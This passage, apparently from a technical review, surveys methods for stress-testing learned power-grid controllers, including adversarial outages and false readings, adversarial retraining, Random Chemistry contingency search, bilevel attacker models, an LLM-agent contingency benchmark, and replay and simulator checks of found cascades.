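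Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, tested controllers on the full 118-bus benchmark. Its opponent can disconnect up to three lines per step, with no more than one in each of three areas. The test used five unseen weeks of 2,017 steps each:

| Controller | Average steps survived | Share of the week |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 13 | 1% |
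| PPO | 113 | 6% |
| PPO with predicted overload risks | 435 | 22% |
| LJN, adapted from a 2023 contest winner | 718 | 36% |

The third controller uses a neural network to predict how heavily each action would load the lines, and chooses among the less risky ones. It survived almost four times as long as plain PPO, but on average still failed before the end of the second day. The benchmark also includes scheduled maintenance and highly variable wind and solar output, and Dogoulis and Cordy did not repeat the test without the opponent, so these results do not show how many of the failures the opponent caused.

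In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) reports that a PPO controller lasted about 50 of 200 steps after a forced outage on the 14-bus grid. It lasted 158 steps with a filter that simulated each action one step ahead and blocked unsafe ones. These figures are weak evidence because the preprint describes its test grids inconsistently and contains placeholder text.

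### Adversaries that alter measurements

An adversary can also change the readings that the controller receives, rather than the grid itself. Tjhay and colleagues tested this on the 14-bus grid with a learned controller that comes with Grid2Op. False readings can cause a failure only by changing the controller's decisions, so the results are easier to interpret than those from line cuts, where the outage alone may be enough to bring down the grid.

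The study compared three kinds of adversary:

- The *random* adversary imitates faulty sensors. At each step, with a set probability, it picks one reading and either sets it to zero or multiplies it by a random factor. A fault lasts half an hour on average.
- The *gradient-based* adversary changes readings by up to 10% at every step to make the controller's preferred action look worse.
- The *learned* adversary decides when and how to interfere. It can do nothing, replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number, or make changes of up to 10% that push the controller towards a particular action. It learns which of these choices reduce the controller's reward the most.

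Tjhay and colleagues averaged the results over 35 runs of up to 8,064 steps, or four weeks. Survival is relative to the same controller with correct readings.

| Adversary | Survival | Actions changed per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% chance of a new fault per step | about 95% | 6.1 |
| Gradient-based | above 90% | 1.7 |
| Learned | below 30% | 53.4 |

The gradient-based adversary rarely changed the controller's choice. When it did, the new action was more similar to the original than those caused by the other two adversaries. A controller could therefore pass this test comfortably and still be vulnerable to a few well-timed errors.

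The number of changed actions does not fully explain the learned adversary's success. When the random adversary introduced a new fault at every step, it changed 33.7 actions per 1,000, more than half as many as the learned adversary, but did far less damage. Timing and the choice of action probably also mattered.

The comparison is uneven, however, because the 10% limit applies only to the computed changes, and the learned adversary can also blank out readings or replace them with huge numbers. The random adversary can also set readings to zero, but it chooses them without regard to their effect. Tjhay and colleagues do not report which kind of interference caused the failures. If impossible readings caused most of the failures, a simple check on incoming data might prevent them, but small errors would be harder to filter out.

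Some disturbances had lasting effects even when the grid survived. In one run with the learned adversary, the grid took about 20 steps to return to its undisturbed course after one deviation, but about 200 steps, or almost 17 hours, after a smaller one later in the run.

### Retraining on the attacks

Once an adversary has found failures, the controller can be trained on them. This can expose it to many more dangerous situations than ordinary training does. Pan and colleagues tried this with the KAIST controller on the 36-substation grid. They trained it for 100 rounds without attacks and then for another 100 against a fixed adversary. Starting with a trained controller was important because one with random initial weights struggled to learn under attack.

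The table gives the average number of steps survived. Each row is a version of the controller, and each column is the adversary it was tested against.

| Retrained against | No adversary | Random | Weighted random | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Weighted random | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Trained | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Retraining the controller against the trained adversary improved its survival in every test. Without attacks, the retrained controller completed all ten test scenarios and had lower operating costs. The versions retrained against the two random rules improved much less, so extra training alone probably does not explain the result.

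In one example, retraining prevented a cascade. After a line cut, the original controller let another line overload at the next step. The grid became unstable by step 6 and soon blacked out. After the same cut, the retrained controller spread the load better and kept the grid running.

The main objection is that a controller may learn to resist only the adversary it trained against. The table contains some evidence for this. The controller retrained against random cuts survived longer against both random rules, but lasted only 24 steps against the trained adversary, down from 46 before retraining. That drop is not much larger than the uncertainty in the figures, but there is no sign of improvement.

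In the last row, retraining against the trained adversary also helped against the random ones, which is evidence against the objection. But all of these adversaries could cut only the same set of about 10 of the 59 lines, so the results do not show how the controller would respond to losing any of the others.

The 333-step figure requires particular caution because it was measured against an adversary trained to defeat the old controller. Pan and colleagues do not report training a new adversary against the retrained controller. In Sitorus and colleagues' ship tests, the adversary regained most of its lost success after further training, and a new grid adversary might similarly find weaknesses that the old one missed. Even against the old adversary, the retrained controller lasted less than 28 hours of the three days on average.

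A fairer test would use adversaries that played no part in the retraining. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026), for example, trains separate voltage controllers against two gradient-based attacks and then tests each controller against both. For line cuts, a tester could reserve some lines for the final test, or train an adversary from scratch once the controller is finished.

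Training scores cannot replace such tests. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) reports that controllers trained with an opponent earned lower rewards but had less varied results over five training runs, which it describes as a sign of more stable and robust policies. But consistent results against one opponent do not show how a controller would perform against another.

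### Training both sides together

In principle, the controller and the adversary could keep learning from each other. If $\theta$ stands for the controller's weights, $\theta'$ for the adversary's and $J$ for the controller's expected total reward, the aim is

$$\max_{\theta} \; \min_{\theta'} \; J(\theta, \theta').$$

Pan and colleagues left for future work the problem of finding the controller that does best against the adversary that harms it most. They cite earlier evidence that alternating between training the controller and training the adversary is slow and does not make the controller more robust.

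Fischer, Memmen and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Resilience Learning*, proposed training an attacker and a defender on the same simulated system. Each agent observes the other's actions only as changes in the grid, with no indication that another agent exists. The longer-term aim was to compare grid designs and find those that favor the defender.

The demonstration used a small grid with four generators, six transformers and six loads. The attacker controlled the transformers' voltage settings, and the defender controlled the generators and loads. The attacker earned positive rewards when the average voltage was more than 5% away from its nominal value. Late in the run, the attacker had pushed voltages above that limit despite the defender's efforts. The grid model was static and the test concerned voltage, so the demonstration did not test for cascading line failures.

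Fischer and colleagues could not fully explain why the defender lost. Both agents had collected similar numbers of positive rewards, possibly because the simulator calculated each agent's reward immediately after that agent acted. The attacker could earn a reward by pushing the voltage out of range, and the defender could then earn one by bringing it back. As a result, the rewards alone did not show that the grid was in trouble.

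## Searching for sets of outages that start a cascade

Pan and colleagues' adversary cut one line at a time, with hours between cuts. A storm can take out several lines within minutes, and any line on the grid may be among them. The search must then cover sets of outages, and the main difficulty is the number of possible sets.

### How quickly the sets multiply

A grid with $N$ components can lose $k$ of them in

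$$\binom{N}{k} = \frac{N!}{k!\,(N-k)!}$$

different ways. The table compares a small test grid with a model of the Polish transmission grid. Branches are lines and transformers.

| Grid | Branches | Pairs | Triples | Quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39-node test grid | 46 | 1,035 | 15,180 | 163,185 |
| Polish grid | 2,896 | 4.2 million | 4.0 billion | 2.9 trillion |

*Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry* (Rezaei, Hines and Eppstein, 2014) reports that simulating one cascade on the Polish grid takes 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. At that speed, one computer would need about three weeks to simulate every pair of outages and around 50 years to simulate every triple.

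Very few of these sets cause large blackouts. Rezaei and colleagues call a set dangerous if it causes a blackout of at least 5% of demand, and minimal if no smaller set within it is dangerous. An exhaustive search of the Polish grid found 540 dangerous pairs, or about one in 7,800. They estimate about 64,000 minimal dangerous triples, or one in 63,000.

Dangerous pairs are rare partly because two lines picked at random are usually far apart, so their losses don't push power onto the same neighbours. Clarfeld, Hines and colleagues (2019), in *Risk of Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Outages*, found that the branches in dangerous pairs were much closer together than those in harmless pairs. Their synthetic model of the western US grid has 12,706 branches and about 81 million pairs, 19 times as many pairs as the Polish grid, but only 564 are dangerous. The four-line grid is unrepresentative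 because all six of its pairs are fatal.

### The Random Chemistry algorithm

Random Chemistry avoids looking for a small dangerous set directly. It starts with a set so large that a blackout is likely, then discards outages while the blackout persists. Researchers had already used it to search genetic data. Rezaei and colleagues' version works as follows:

1. Pick 80 branches at random, remove them all at once and simulate the result. Repeat until a set causes a large blackout.
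2. Pick 40 of those 80 at random, restore the others and simulate again. If there is still a large blackout, keep the 40. If not, try another random 40 from the same 80.
3. Shrink the set in the same way to 20, 14, 10, 7 and finally 5 branches. If 20 attempts at any size produce no large blackout, start again with a new set of 80.
4. Test all the pairs among the last five branches, then the triples, and so on. Stop at the first set that causes a large blackout. This set is minimal because the search has already tested all the smaller ones, apart from single outages, which the grid was set up to survive.

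This works because a set of 80 branches contains 3,160 pairs and 82,160 triples. If dangerous sets were spread evenly over the Polish grid, an 80-branch set would contain an average of 0.4 dangerous pairs and 1.3 minimal dangerous triples. A random half of the set keeps any given pair about a quarter of the time, so at least one of 20 random halves almost always contains it.

Each success takes about 47 simulations, including those for failed attempts. Finding one dangerous pair by testing pairs at random would take about 7,800. Random Chemistry also doesn't need a robustness score, because it begins with sets of outages that often start a cascade.

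### How it compares with Monte Carlo sampling

Rezaei and colleagues compared how many simulations each method needed to estimate the risk of large blackouts. They defined risk as the size of each blackout multiplied by its probability, added up over all possible outage sets. For dangerous sets of size $k$, the Random Chemistry estimate is

$$\hat{R}_k = \frac{\hat{m}_k}{n_k} \sum_{d} S(d) \prod_{i \in d} p_i,$$

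where $S(d)$ is the size of the blackout that set $d$ causes and $p_i$ is the probability that branch $i$ is out. The sum covers the $n_k$ different minimal sets found so far, and $\hat{m}_k$ is an estimate of how many exist.

That estimate is based on how often a search finds a set that was already found, which happens more as fewer new sets remain. Rezaei and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of new sets per search. For pairs of outages on the Polish grid, three separate trials all converged on 540, the correct number.

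On both the Polish grid and RTS-96, a test grid with 120 branches, the risk estimate settled with less than a hundredth of the simulations that Monte Carlo sampling needed. For the Polish grid, the 95% intervals were:

| Simulations | Monte Carlo | Random Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 44.5 to 62.8 kW | 50.07 to 50.36 kW |
| 20 million | 48.3 to 52.3 kW | 50.46 to 50.49 kW |

The Monte Carlo interval after 20 million simulations was still much wider than the Random Chemistry interval after one million. However, the Random Chemistry intervals are slightly too narrow. The one from one million simulations does not contain the later estimate of 50.48 kW, because the estimated number of dangerous triples was still changing.

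The methods differed most in which sets they found. Random Chemistry found all 540 dangerous pairs and 38,212 minimal triples, while Monte Carlo found 440 pairs and 41 minimal triples. Random Chemistry is therefore far more useful to an engineer who wants a list of weak points, even if the two methods' estimates of overall risk eventually agree.

If branches fail independently, as the comparison assumes, dangerous pairs, with or without further outages, account for 99.2% of the risk on the Polish grid. Clarfeld and colleagues found that triples matter more when nearby lines tend to fail together, as they do in a storm. The simulator also uses a linear approximation of power flow and leaves out voltage collapse and hidden faults in protection equipment. The Polish failure rates are random values because real ones were not available.

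Two findings would help someone choosing what to test. Halving the failure probabilities of just three branches cut the risk on the Polish grid by a third. On RTS-96, the risk of very large blackouts was highest at about 70% of normal demand, so testing only heavy demand would have missed the worst conditions. At moderate demand, the cheapest generators were far from the customers, so long-distance lines carried more power.

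### An attacker and an operator

Random Chemistry collects dangerous sets but does not aim for the worst one. Two-level optimisation does. An attacker removes up to $k$ lines, and an operator then adjusts the generators and disconnects as few customers as possible:

$$\max_{x \in X_k} \eta(x), \qquad \eta(x) = \min_{y \in Y(x)} \text{load shed}(x, y).$$

Here $x$ records which lines remain, $X_k$ contains the attacker's permitted choices, and $Y(x)$ contains the operator settings that keep the remaining grid within its limits.

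In the four-line grid at 90 MW, losing two lines gives $\eta = 10$ MW. The operator disconnects 10 MW of demand, and the two remaining lines carry 40 MW each. If the operator did nothing, both lines would trip and the town would lose all 90 MW. The method therefore measures the damage that even a perfect response cannot prevent, and it does not model cascades.

The operator's problem must be solved again for every set of outages. *Sparse Neural Approximations for Bilevel Adversarial Problems in Power Grids* (Cho, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 15 candidate lines on a 118-node grid. There are 3,003 ways to lose five of those lines. Checking each one takes 24 seconds, so checking them all takes about 20 hours for a single pattern of demand.

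They replaced most of that work with a neural network that predicts $\eta$ from the demand and the lines in service. A standard solver can then find the outage set with the highest prediction. But the solver may pick a set whose damage the network has overestimated. A second version therefore adds a simplified form of the power-flow equations, which rules out physically impossible losses. Both versions keep up to ten of the best candidates and check them with the full equations.

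The table shows how far the load lost fell short of the worst case that exhaustive checking found. Each entry gives the average shortfall, with the largest in brackets.

| Test on the 118-node grid | Network alone | Network with power-flow equations |
|---|---|---|
| Outages like those in training | 7.6% (34.5%) | 3.7% (18.6%) |
| Up to five outages, trained mostly on three or fewer | 13.3% (39.4%) | 6.5% (19.2%) |
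| 31 candidate lines, trained mostly on 15 | 17.5% (49.5%) | 11.2% (37.4%) |

The better version took less than 20 seconds per demand pattern. That time excludes the hardest part of the search, because Cho and colleagues chose the 15 lines by testing every triple at normal demand. Accuracy fell when they added less familiar lines. They also excluded outages that split the grid into islands, which removed some of the events most relevant to cascades.

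Finding a damaging attack can also be much easier than proving that no better one exists. In *Identifying the Smallest Adversarial Load Perturbations that Render DC-OPF Infeasible*, Chevalier and Wheeler (2025) searched for the smallest change in demand that generators cannot meet within the grid's limits. On a 14-node grid, a commercial solver found the correct answer within an hour, but by then it had not ruled out any smaller change, even one close to zero.

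### Weakening lines gradually

A line is normally either in service or out, so a search has no gradient for choosing which line to remove next. *Adversarially Robust Learning for Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (Donti, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) provides one by allowing partial outages. Each line or generator $j$ has an outage level $y_j$ between 0 and 1, and the levels may add up to at most $k$. For a line, a level of 0.3 reduces its admittance by 30%.

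The search calculates how the grid responds, finds which small increases in the outage levels would do the most damage, and adjusts the levels in that direction. If their total exceeds $k$, it lowers them to fit the limit. Each step takes about as long for three outages as for one, although there are vastly more possible sets of three.

Partial outages can be hard to convert into real ones. In the four-line grid at 90 MW, weakening three lines by two-thirds each counts the same as cutting two lines, and leaves the fourth line carrying 45 MW. But rounding each partial outage to the nearest whole one would cut all three lines, which exceeds the limit of two. The worst attack that Donti and colleagues found on a 14-node grid was also a mixture of partial outages. A tester would need to convert such a mixture into whole outages and simulate them before claiming a counterexample.

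Donti and colleagues mainly used the attacks to improve a generation schedule. They alternated between finding a damaging attack and adjusting the generators to withstand it. On a 4,622-node grid with more than 38 billion possible triples, this took 21 minutes on a laptop. They then tested the result on 428,730 random triples:

| Generation schedule | Triples that broke a limit |
|---|---|
| Lowest cost, ignoring outages | 4,086 |
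| Designed for single outages | 5,391 |
| Adjusted against the attacks | 1,122 |

Of the 1,122 remaining violations, 191 did not occur under the lowest-cost schedule, so the adjustment created some new weaknesses. The schedule designed for single outages did worse on triple outages than the one that ignored outages. The tests checked only whether the grid stayed within its limits after the outages, not whether a cascade followed.

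In *Modeling and Identification of Worst-Case Cascading Failures in Power Systems*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2017) include the cascade in the search. They replace the abrupt trip of an overloaded line with a smooth but very steep curve so they can calculate how an initial disturbance affects the final state of the grid. They then search for a disturbance that leaves as little of the network as possible in service.

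On a 9-node grid, the search found that cutting the line from one generator made three more lines trip, then another four, until no customer had power. On a 14-node grid, the worst disturbance reduced one line's ability to carry power by about a third and left eight nodes isolated. Both results start from a disturbance to only one line, so they do not show that the method can find dangerous combinations. The curve is also so steep that its slope is zero except very close to a line's limit, which gives the search little guidance, so it relies on restarting from random points.

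*Identification and Analysis of Cascading Failures in Power Grids with Protective Actions* (Zhai, Xiao and Zhang, 2019) is a later version that adds an operator who can change generation and disconnect load. The operator acts once, at a fixed stage of the cascade, and makes the smallest adjustment that brings every line within its limit. This operator is not a realistic substitute for a learned controller, which can act at every step and may choose badly.

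### AI agents as contingency searchers

Language models can also choose which outages to simulate. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the 39-node grid, which has 46 branches. Each agent could check 80 of the 1,035 possible pairs of branch outages and had to report the 20 worst. Mylonas and colleagues repeated the task under eight patterns of demand and generation.

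| Search method | Share of the 20 worst pairs reported |
|---|---|
| Pairs with the most heavily loaded lines | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Random choice | 8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Command-R | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% |

GPT-5.5 did better than random choice but worse than a simple ranking by line load. That ranking was one of its tools, so it could have scored 52% by checking the first 80 pairs on the list. GPT-5.5's results varied widely across the eight cases. Qwen3.5 scored the same as another ranking tool, which estimates how flows shift after an outage, and had apparently just followed that tool's list.

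Some low scores had little to do with the search itself. Command-R checked 13% of the worst pairs but usually failed to submit a report. Mistral-Nemo stopped after an average of 28 checks.

The benchmark's severity score adds up overloads and penalises splits in the grid, but it does not simulate the cascade that might follow. The benchmark also has no controller to test. Ranking pairs by line load would not help in the four-line grid, because all the lines carry the same load.

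### Power grids coupled to other networks

Gas-fired power stations need gas, and some gas compressors need electricity, so a failure can spread from one network to the other and back. Suppose the 39-node grid depends on a gas network that also has 46 components. Testing the two networks separately covers 2,070 pairs of failures in total, but misses the 2,116 pairs that combine one failure in each network.

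Rezaei and colleagues note that their approach works with any simulator that calculates the size of the blackout after a given set of outages, so Random Chemistry could in principle start with 80 failures spread across power, gas, water and communications. The simulator would have to represent how each network depends on the others, and the tester would have to decide how to compare a loss of water with a loss of power.

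### When a learned controller responds

All of these searches assume that the grid responds to outages by fixed rules or with the best available action, but a learned controller may do neither. In the four-line grid at 93 MW, two-level optimisation would rate the loss of one line as harmless, although the controller then blacks out the town. Random Chemistry would also need to change, because its last step starts with pairs on the assumption that the grid can survive any single outage, and with this controller a single outage can cause a blackout.

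Order and timing also matter. If the controller switches a line after the first outage, the second one hits a different network. The 39-node grid has 1,035 possible pairs of outages, but if each outage can happen at any five-minute step of a day, there are about 86 million possibilities. An adversary that reacts during the run, like those in the previous section, can choose the second outage after seeing what the controller did.

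Adding an outage may even prevent a failure. Suppose the town has a fifth line, and demand is 93 MW. The controller wrongly opens two lines when four are in service, but does nothing when three are. Losing one line then causes a failure, because the two lines the controller leaves in service must carry 46.5 MW each. If two lines are lost instead, the remaining three can safely carry 31 MW each.

Such reversals seem to matter less under fixed rules. Rezaei and colleagues added every possible third outage to each dangerous pair on the Polish grid, and the size of the blackout usually changed by less than 2%. Their risk formula is based on the assumption that every larger set causes the same blackout as the dangerous set inside it. A tester would have to check that assumption again for a learned controller. Starting with 80 outages could also hide the controller's mistakes, because a grid with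 that much damage may fail whatever the controller does.

Finally, each test takes much longer, because the tester has to simulate the controller's decisions over time rather than a single cascade, which takes half a second. If each step took a tenth of a second, a simulated month would take about 14 minutes, and the 47 simulations for one Random Chemistry result would take 11 hours. Saving the simulator's state just before the outages and simulating only the next few hours would take less time, but would miss failures that develop later.

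## Checking a cascade that a search has found

A search can return a blackout that no controller could have prevented, or one that exists only in the simulator. It may also return a dozen irrelevant outages along with the one that mattered. Before changing a controller because of a counterexample, engineers need to know what caused it, which events it depends on and whether it could happen on a real grid.

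### Replaying the run with another controller

The simplest way to test whether the controller caused a cascade is to rerun the same disturbances with a different controller, or with none. In the four-line grid, suppose line 1 fails when demand is 93 MW. The learned controller opens a second line, and the remaining two trip. With an idle controller, the three remaining lines carry 31 MW each and the town keeps its supply, so the switching action caused the blackout. If lines 1 and 2 both fail when demand is 100 MW, the other two trip whichever controller is running.

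When the learned controller and the idle controller both fail, a different controller might still have prevented the cascade. An idle controller is a good baseline for finding harmful actions but a poor one for finding missed opportunities, because it never acts. A baseline that could disconnect customers would drop 20 MW of demand after the double outage and keep the other 80 MW supplied. That would count against the learned controller only if it could also disconnect customers, and in this example it can only open lines.

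The tester can also isolate the effect of each switching action by replaying the run with the same learned controller and blocking one action at a time. If two actions were each enough to cause the cascade, it will still happen when only one is blocked, so the tester also has to block both together.

### When later disturbances depend on the controller

These replays are easy to interpret because outages in the four-line grid do not depend on the controller's actions. On a real grid they may. Suppose a learned controller opens a line, which pushes a neighbouring line close to its limit for several hours. The disturbance model gives a heavily loaded line a failure probability of 0.01 and a lightly loaded one 0.001. The neighbour fails, another line fails soon afterwards, and a cascade follows. If the tester imposes both outages with an idle controller, the grid may still black out, and the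 learned controller will then appear not to have caused the cascade. But if it had not opened the first line, the neighbour would have been lightly loaded and would probably have stayed in service.

Replaying the random numbers instead of the outages avoids this mistake. Suppose the simulator draws a number between 0 and 1 for each line, and the line fails if the number is below its failure probability. With a draw of 0.005, the line then fails under a heavy load but not under a light one. Both runs use the same random numbers, but the outages in each run depend on the state of its grid.

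However, the random numbers can become misaligned between simulations. If one grid has an extra line in service, its simulator draws an extra number, and every later draw shifts by one place. Giving each component its own random sequence prevents this.

An adversary that reacts during the run causes a similar difficulty, because it chose its second cut after seeing how the learned controller responded to the first. Replaying those cuts against the baseline tends to make the baseline look strong, because they were aimed at a different controller. Letting the adversary choose new cuts is fair only if it has also trained against the baseline, as the ship tests by Sitorus and colleagues showed.

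### Searching two simulators at once

Replaying counterexamples one by one wastes effort if most of them are unavoidable. Differential AST, the variant that Lee and colleagues used on ACAS X, searches directly for runs in which only the system under test fails.

Two copies of the simulator run with the same random seed at every step and differ only in the system they contain. They produce the same disturbances as long as the two systems behave alike. Once the systems' behaviour differs, the same seed can produce different disturbances in each copy. Giving both copies a new shared seed at the next step keeps their random numbers from drifting further out of alignment.

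The reward extends the one for ordinary AST. Let $F_i$ be the bonus $R_E$ if copy $i$ fails, and minus its miss distance if it does not. The total reward for a run is

$$F_1 - F_2 + \sum_t \left[\log p\left(x_t^{(1)} \mid s_t^{(1)}\right) + \log p\left(x_t^{(2)} \mid s_t^{(2)}\right)\right],$$

where copy 1 contains the system under test and copy 2 the baseline. The tree search itself does not change, because it treats the pair as one large simulator.

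The table shows this reward for the four-line grid, with an idle controller as the baseline and a bonus of 100. The totals include the log-probabilities.

| Run | Learned controller | Idle controller | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 fails, demand is 93 MW | fails: +100 | 9 MW to spare: +9 | 87 |
| No line fails, demand is 115 MW | 11.3 MW to spare: −11.3 | 11.3 MW to spare: +11.3 | 0 |
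| Line 1 fails, demand is 115 MW | 1.7 MW to spare: −1.7 | 1.7 MW to spare: +1.7 | −14 |
| Lines 1 and 2 fail, demand is 100 MW | fails: +100 | fails: −100 | −28 |

With the same bonus, ordinary AST scored the double outage only three points below the controller's mistake. Here the double outage ranks last, below a run in which nothing goes wrong.

As in ordinary AST, severity does not count, so the bonuses also cancel when both controllers fail but one does far more damage.

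### ACAS X against the older TCAS

Lee and colleagues first looked for situations in which ACAS X did worse than TCAS. They searched 2,700 two-aircraft starting situations, with 3,000 iterations for each, and kept the ten highest-scoring runs from each search. Of the resulting 27,000 runs, 28 contained a near-collision, and these came from 10 starting situations. They then looked for situations in which TCAS did worse and found 39 near-collisions from 22 starting situations.

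In larger random-sampling studies, ACAS X also had a lower probability of a near-collision than TCAS, by 17% to 54% depending on the set of encounters. The counts from differential AST are not failure rates, though, because several of the ten runs from one start may be variations on the same event. The number of starting situations is probably a better guide to how widespread each system's weaknesses are.

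The individual runs are more useful to a designer than the totals. In one run, two aircraft approached each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X instructed both to level off, but they crossed in altitude before they could do so. It then issued stronger instructions in the same directions, which brought them back together. TCAS gave no instructions in the same situation and no near-collision occurred, so ACAS X caused this failure by intervening, like the grid controller that opens a line at 93 MW.

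Lee and colleagues connect this case to ACAS X's tendency to alert late, which reduces unnecessary alerts. On one set of encounters, it alerted 52% less often than TCAS. Making it alert earlier might prevent some of these near-collisions but would cause more unnecessary alerts. A grid operator could face a similar choice if a new controller switched lines less often than the old one and occasionally acted too late.

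### Removing events the cascade does not need

Search results often contain disturbances that had no effect on the outcome. The adversary that Pan and colleagues trained could make as many as 17 cuts in three days, and an engineer reviewing such a run can't easily tell which of them mattered.

To find out which disturbances are needed to cause the cascade, the tester deletes one, reruns the learned controller and leaves the disturbance out if the cascade still happens. The tester repeats this until deleting any one of the remaining disturbances would prevent the cascade. Programmers use the same method, called delta debugging, to reduce an input that crashes a program. Random Chemistry shrinks sets of outages in a similar way, but with a learned controller, each deletion can also change the controller's later actions.

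When 17 cuts are deleted one at a time, finding the first unnecessary cut takes at most 17 runs. Finding the next takes at most 16, and so on, for a total of at most 153. If simulating each five-minute step takes a tenth of a second, a three-day run takes about a minute and a half, and all 153 runs take less than four hours. Trying to delete half the list at once is often quicker.

The tester can then shrink whatever is left by shortening outages, reducing sensor errors and moving demand towards its usual level.

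The order of these changes can affect the result. Suppose a search of the four-line grid returns a run in which line 1 fails, demand is 93 MW, the controller opens line 2, and line 3 then fails. The town would also lose power with an idle controller, because lines 1 and 3 fail anyway. Replaying the full run with an idle controller would therefore lead to the conclusion that the learned controller was not at fault.

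If the tester deletes the failure of line 3, the learned controller still causes a blackout, but the idle controller no longer does. The tester can now see the learned controller's mistake, which was hidden in the first replay. But if the tester starts by moving demand to 100 MW, the learned controller leaves the lines alone and the two outages still cause a blackout. Removing either outage would now prevent the blackout, so the tester ends up with an ordinary double outage and no sign of the mistake. The tester can guard against this by trying the simplifications in several orders and repeating the replay with the idle controller after each change.

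Once only the necessary events remain, the tester can vary them to help explain how the cascade happens. With line 1 out of service, the tester can run the controller at every whole megawatt of demand from 90 to 115. The failures cluster around 93 MW, so the engineer knows to look for a fault at low demand. A binary search between 93 MW and normal demand would be quicker but could miss a second band of failures.

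Lee and colleagues found that most near-collisions in their tests required a combination of events. The altitude crossing during a pilot's delay, for example, led to a near-collision partly because the aircraft were turning towards each other and one of them had already changed its vertical speed twice.

### Whether the disturbances could happen

AST reports how likely a run is under the disturbance model, but that likelihood covers only the events the adversary chose, not the assumptions built into the simulator. In the aircraft tests, pilots always obeyed instructions after a fixed delay, so the reported likelihoods don't include the chance that a pilot would respond differently.

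Some of the failures depended on the timing of the pilots' responses. In one TCAS run, two aircraft approached almost head-on at the same altitude, and the first instructions arrived just as they crossed. By the time the pilots responded, following the instructions brought the aircraft closer together. TCAS reversed the instructions, but the pilots again responded too late, and the third crossing ended in a near-collision. A quicker or less regular response might have prevented this, which a tester could check by rerunning the case with a range of delays. A grid tester could likewise vary the time that operators and protection equipment take to act.

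The starting situation can also be unrealistic. One ACAS X run began with the aircraft in positions that Lee and colleagues were not sure real flights could reach. The search holds the start fixed, so the reward does not penalize an improbable start. For a grid, a tester can begin the simulation a few days earlier, in an ordinary state, and check whether the learned controller ever brings the network into the layout where the counterexample starts.

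Limits on the adversary help, but they still allow odd behaviour. Sitorus and colleagues let each attacking ship turn by at most 30 degrees at a waypoint and required it to keep moving towards its destination. In one situation, the ship under test was much faster than both attackers, and two of the three learning algorithms failed to cause a collision. The third caused one with a wide approach followed by a sharp turn. Those manoeuvres stayed within the limits, but an experienced mariner would have to judge whether a real ship would make them.

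### Replaying the run in a more detailed simulator

A search needs thousands of simulations, so it usually uses a simple model of the grid. Many cascade models use the *DC approximation*, a linear version of the power-flow equations that ignores changes in voltage. These models remove the overloaded lines, recalculate the steady flows and repeat. A *dynamic* model also tracks generator speeds, voltages and protection-relay timers from moment to moment.

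The difference matters because much of a cascade can happen quickly. *Dynamic Modeling of Cascading Failure in Power Systems* (Song, Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues, 2014) presents a dynamic simulator called COSMIC and uses it on a 39-node grid. After two lines failed, the simulated grid oscillated for about 52 seconds before the next line tripped. Five more tripped within a second. A simulator with five-minute steps cannot show such a sequence, and a controller that acts once per step could not interrupt it.

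Song and colleagues also compared COSMIC with a DC simulator on a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid. They started both with the same 336 pairs of outages, all of which earlier research had linked to large cascades. To measure agreement, they divided the number of lines that failed in both simulators by the number that failed in either:

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the sets of lines that failed in each simulator after the initial pair. A value of 1 means the sets are identical.

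| Average over 336 pairs | Dynamic simulator | DC simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Demand lost | 23,873 MW | 3,040 MW |
| Further lines lost | 7.5 | 26.7 |

The average agreement was only 0.19, partly because the DC cascades were much longer. Even if every line lost in the dynamic simulator had also failed in the DC one, agreement would be only about 0.28 for cascades of these average lengths. When Song and colleagues counted just the first ten line failures, agreement rose to 0.35, and some cascades matched perfectly. They conclude that the simulators tend to agree early in a cascade, which seems generous because most of the lines still differed.

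The larger loss of demand in the dynamic simulator is not necessarily more realistic. When COSMIC cannot solve its equations for part of the grid, it records that part as blacked out. In a separate test of 1,200 random pairs of outages, 31 runs counted as total blackouts for this reason, while another 88 had further failures but were solved. An adversary rewarded for blackouts could easily learn to choose outages that make the solver fail rather than outages that cause real cascades. A tester should therefore rerun unsolved cases with different numerical settings before calling them cascades.

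Assumptions about how customers' demand responds to voltage also matter. When Song and colleagues varied them, the average loss over the same 1,200 pairs ranged from 644 MW to 889 MW.

Researchers who have compared models disagree about how far to trust the simple ones. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing Different Models for Investigating Cascading Failures in Power Systems*, cut one line of a 9-node grid in three models. The model based only on the network's layout soon diverged from the other two. The DC model and a fuller alternating-current (AC) model had similar flows before and immediately after the cut, but at the next stage the AC solver failed to find a solution. Zhai and colleagues consider the DC model a good substitute on small grids, but their evidence comes from one outage, and they could not compare the two models once the AC solver had failed.

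In *Cascading Failures in Power Grids* (2022), a DC analysis of attacks on highly connected nodes predicted fewer lost nodes than a dynamic model did. It also missed a collapse in which the grid became unstable in the moments after the attack. *Benefits and Challenges of Dynamic Modelling of Cascading Failures in Power Systems* (2022) found that, on a 200-node grid, failures initially spread faster in the static model than in the dynamic one. The two models agreed on long-term interactions between failures but differed on shorter-term ones. These differences fit poorly with the early agreement that Song and colleagues describe, although the studies used different grids and measures.

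A tester should therefore not expect a whole cascade to repeat in a second simulator. For a learned controller, the beginning of the cascade usually matters most. If the controller opens the same line in both simulators and the same overload follows, the mistake is probably real, even if the later trips differ.

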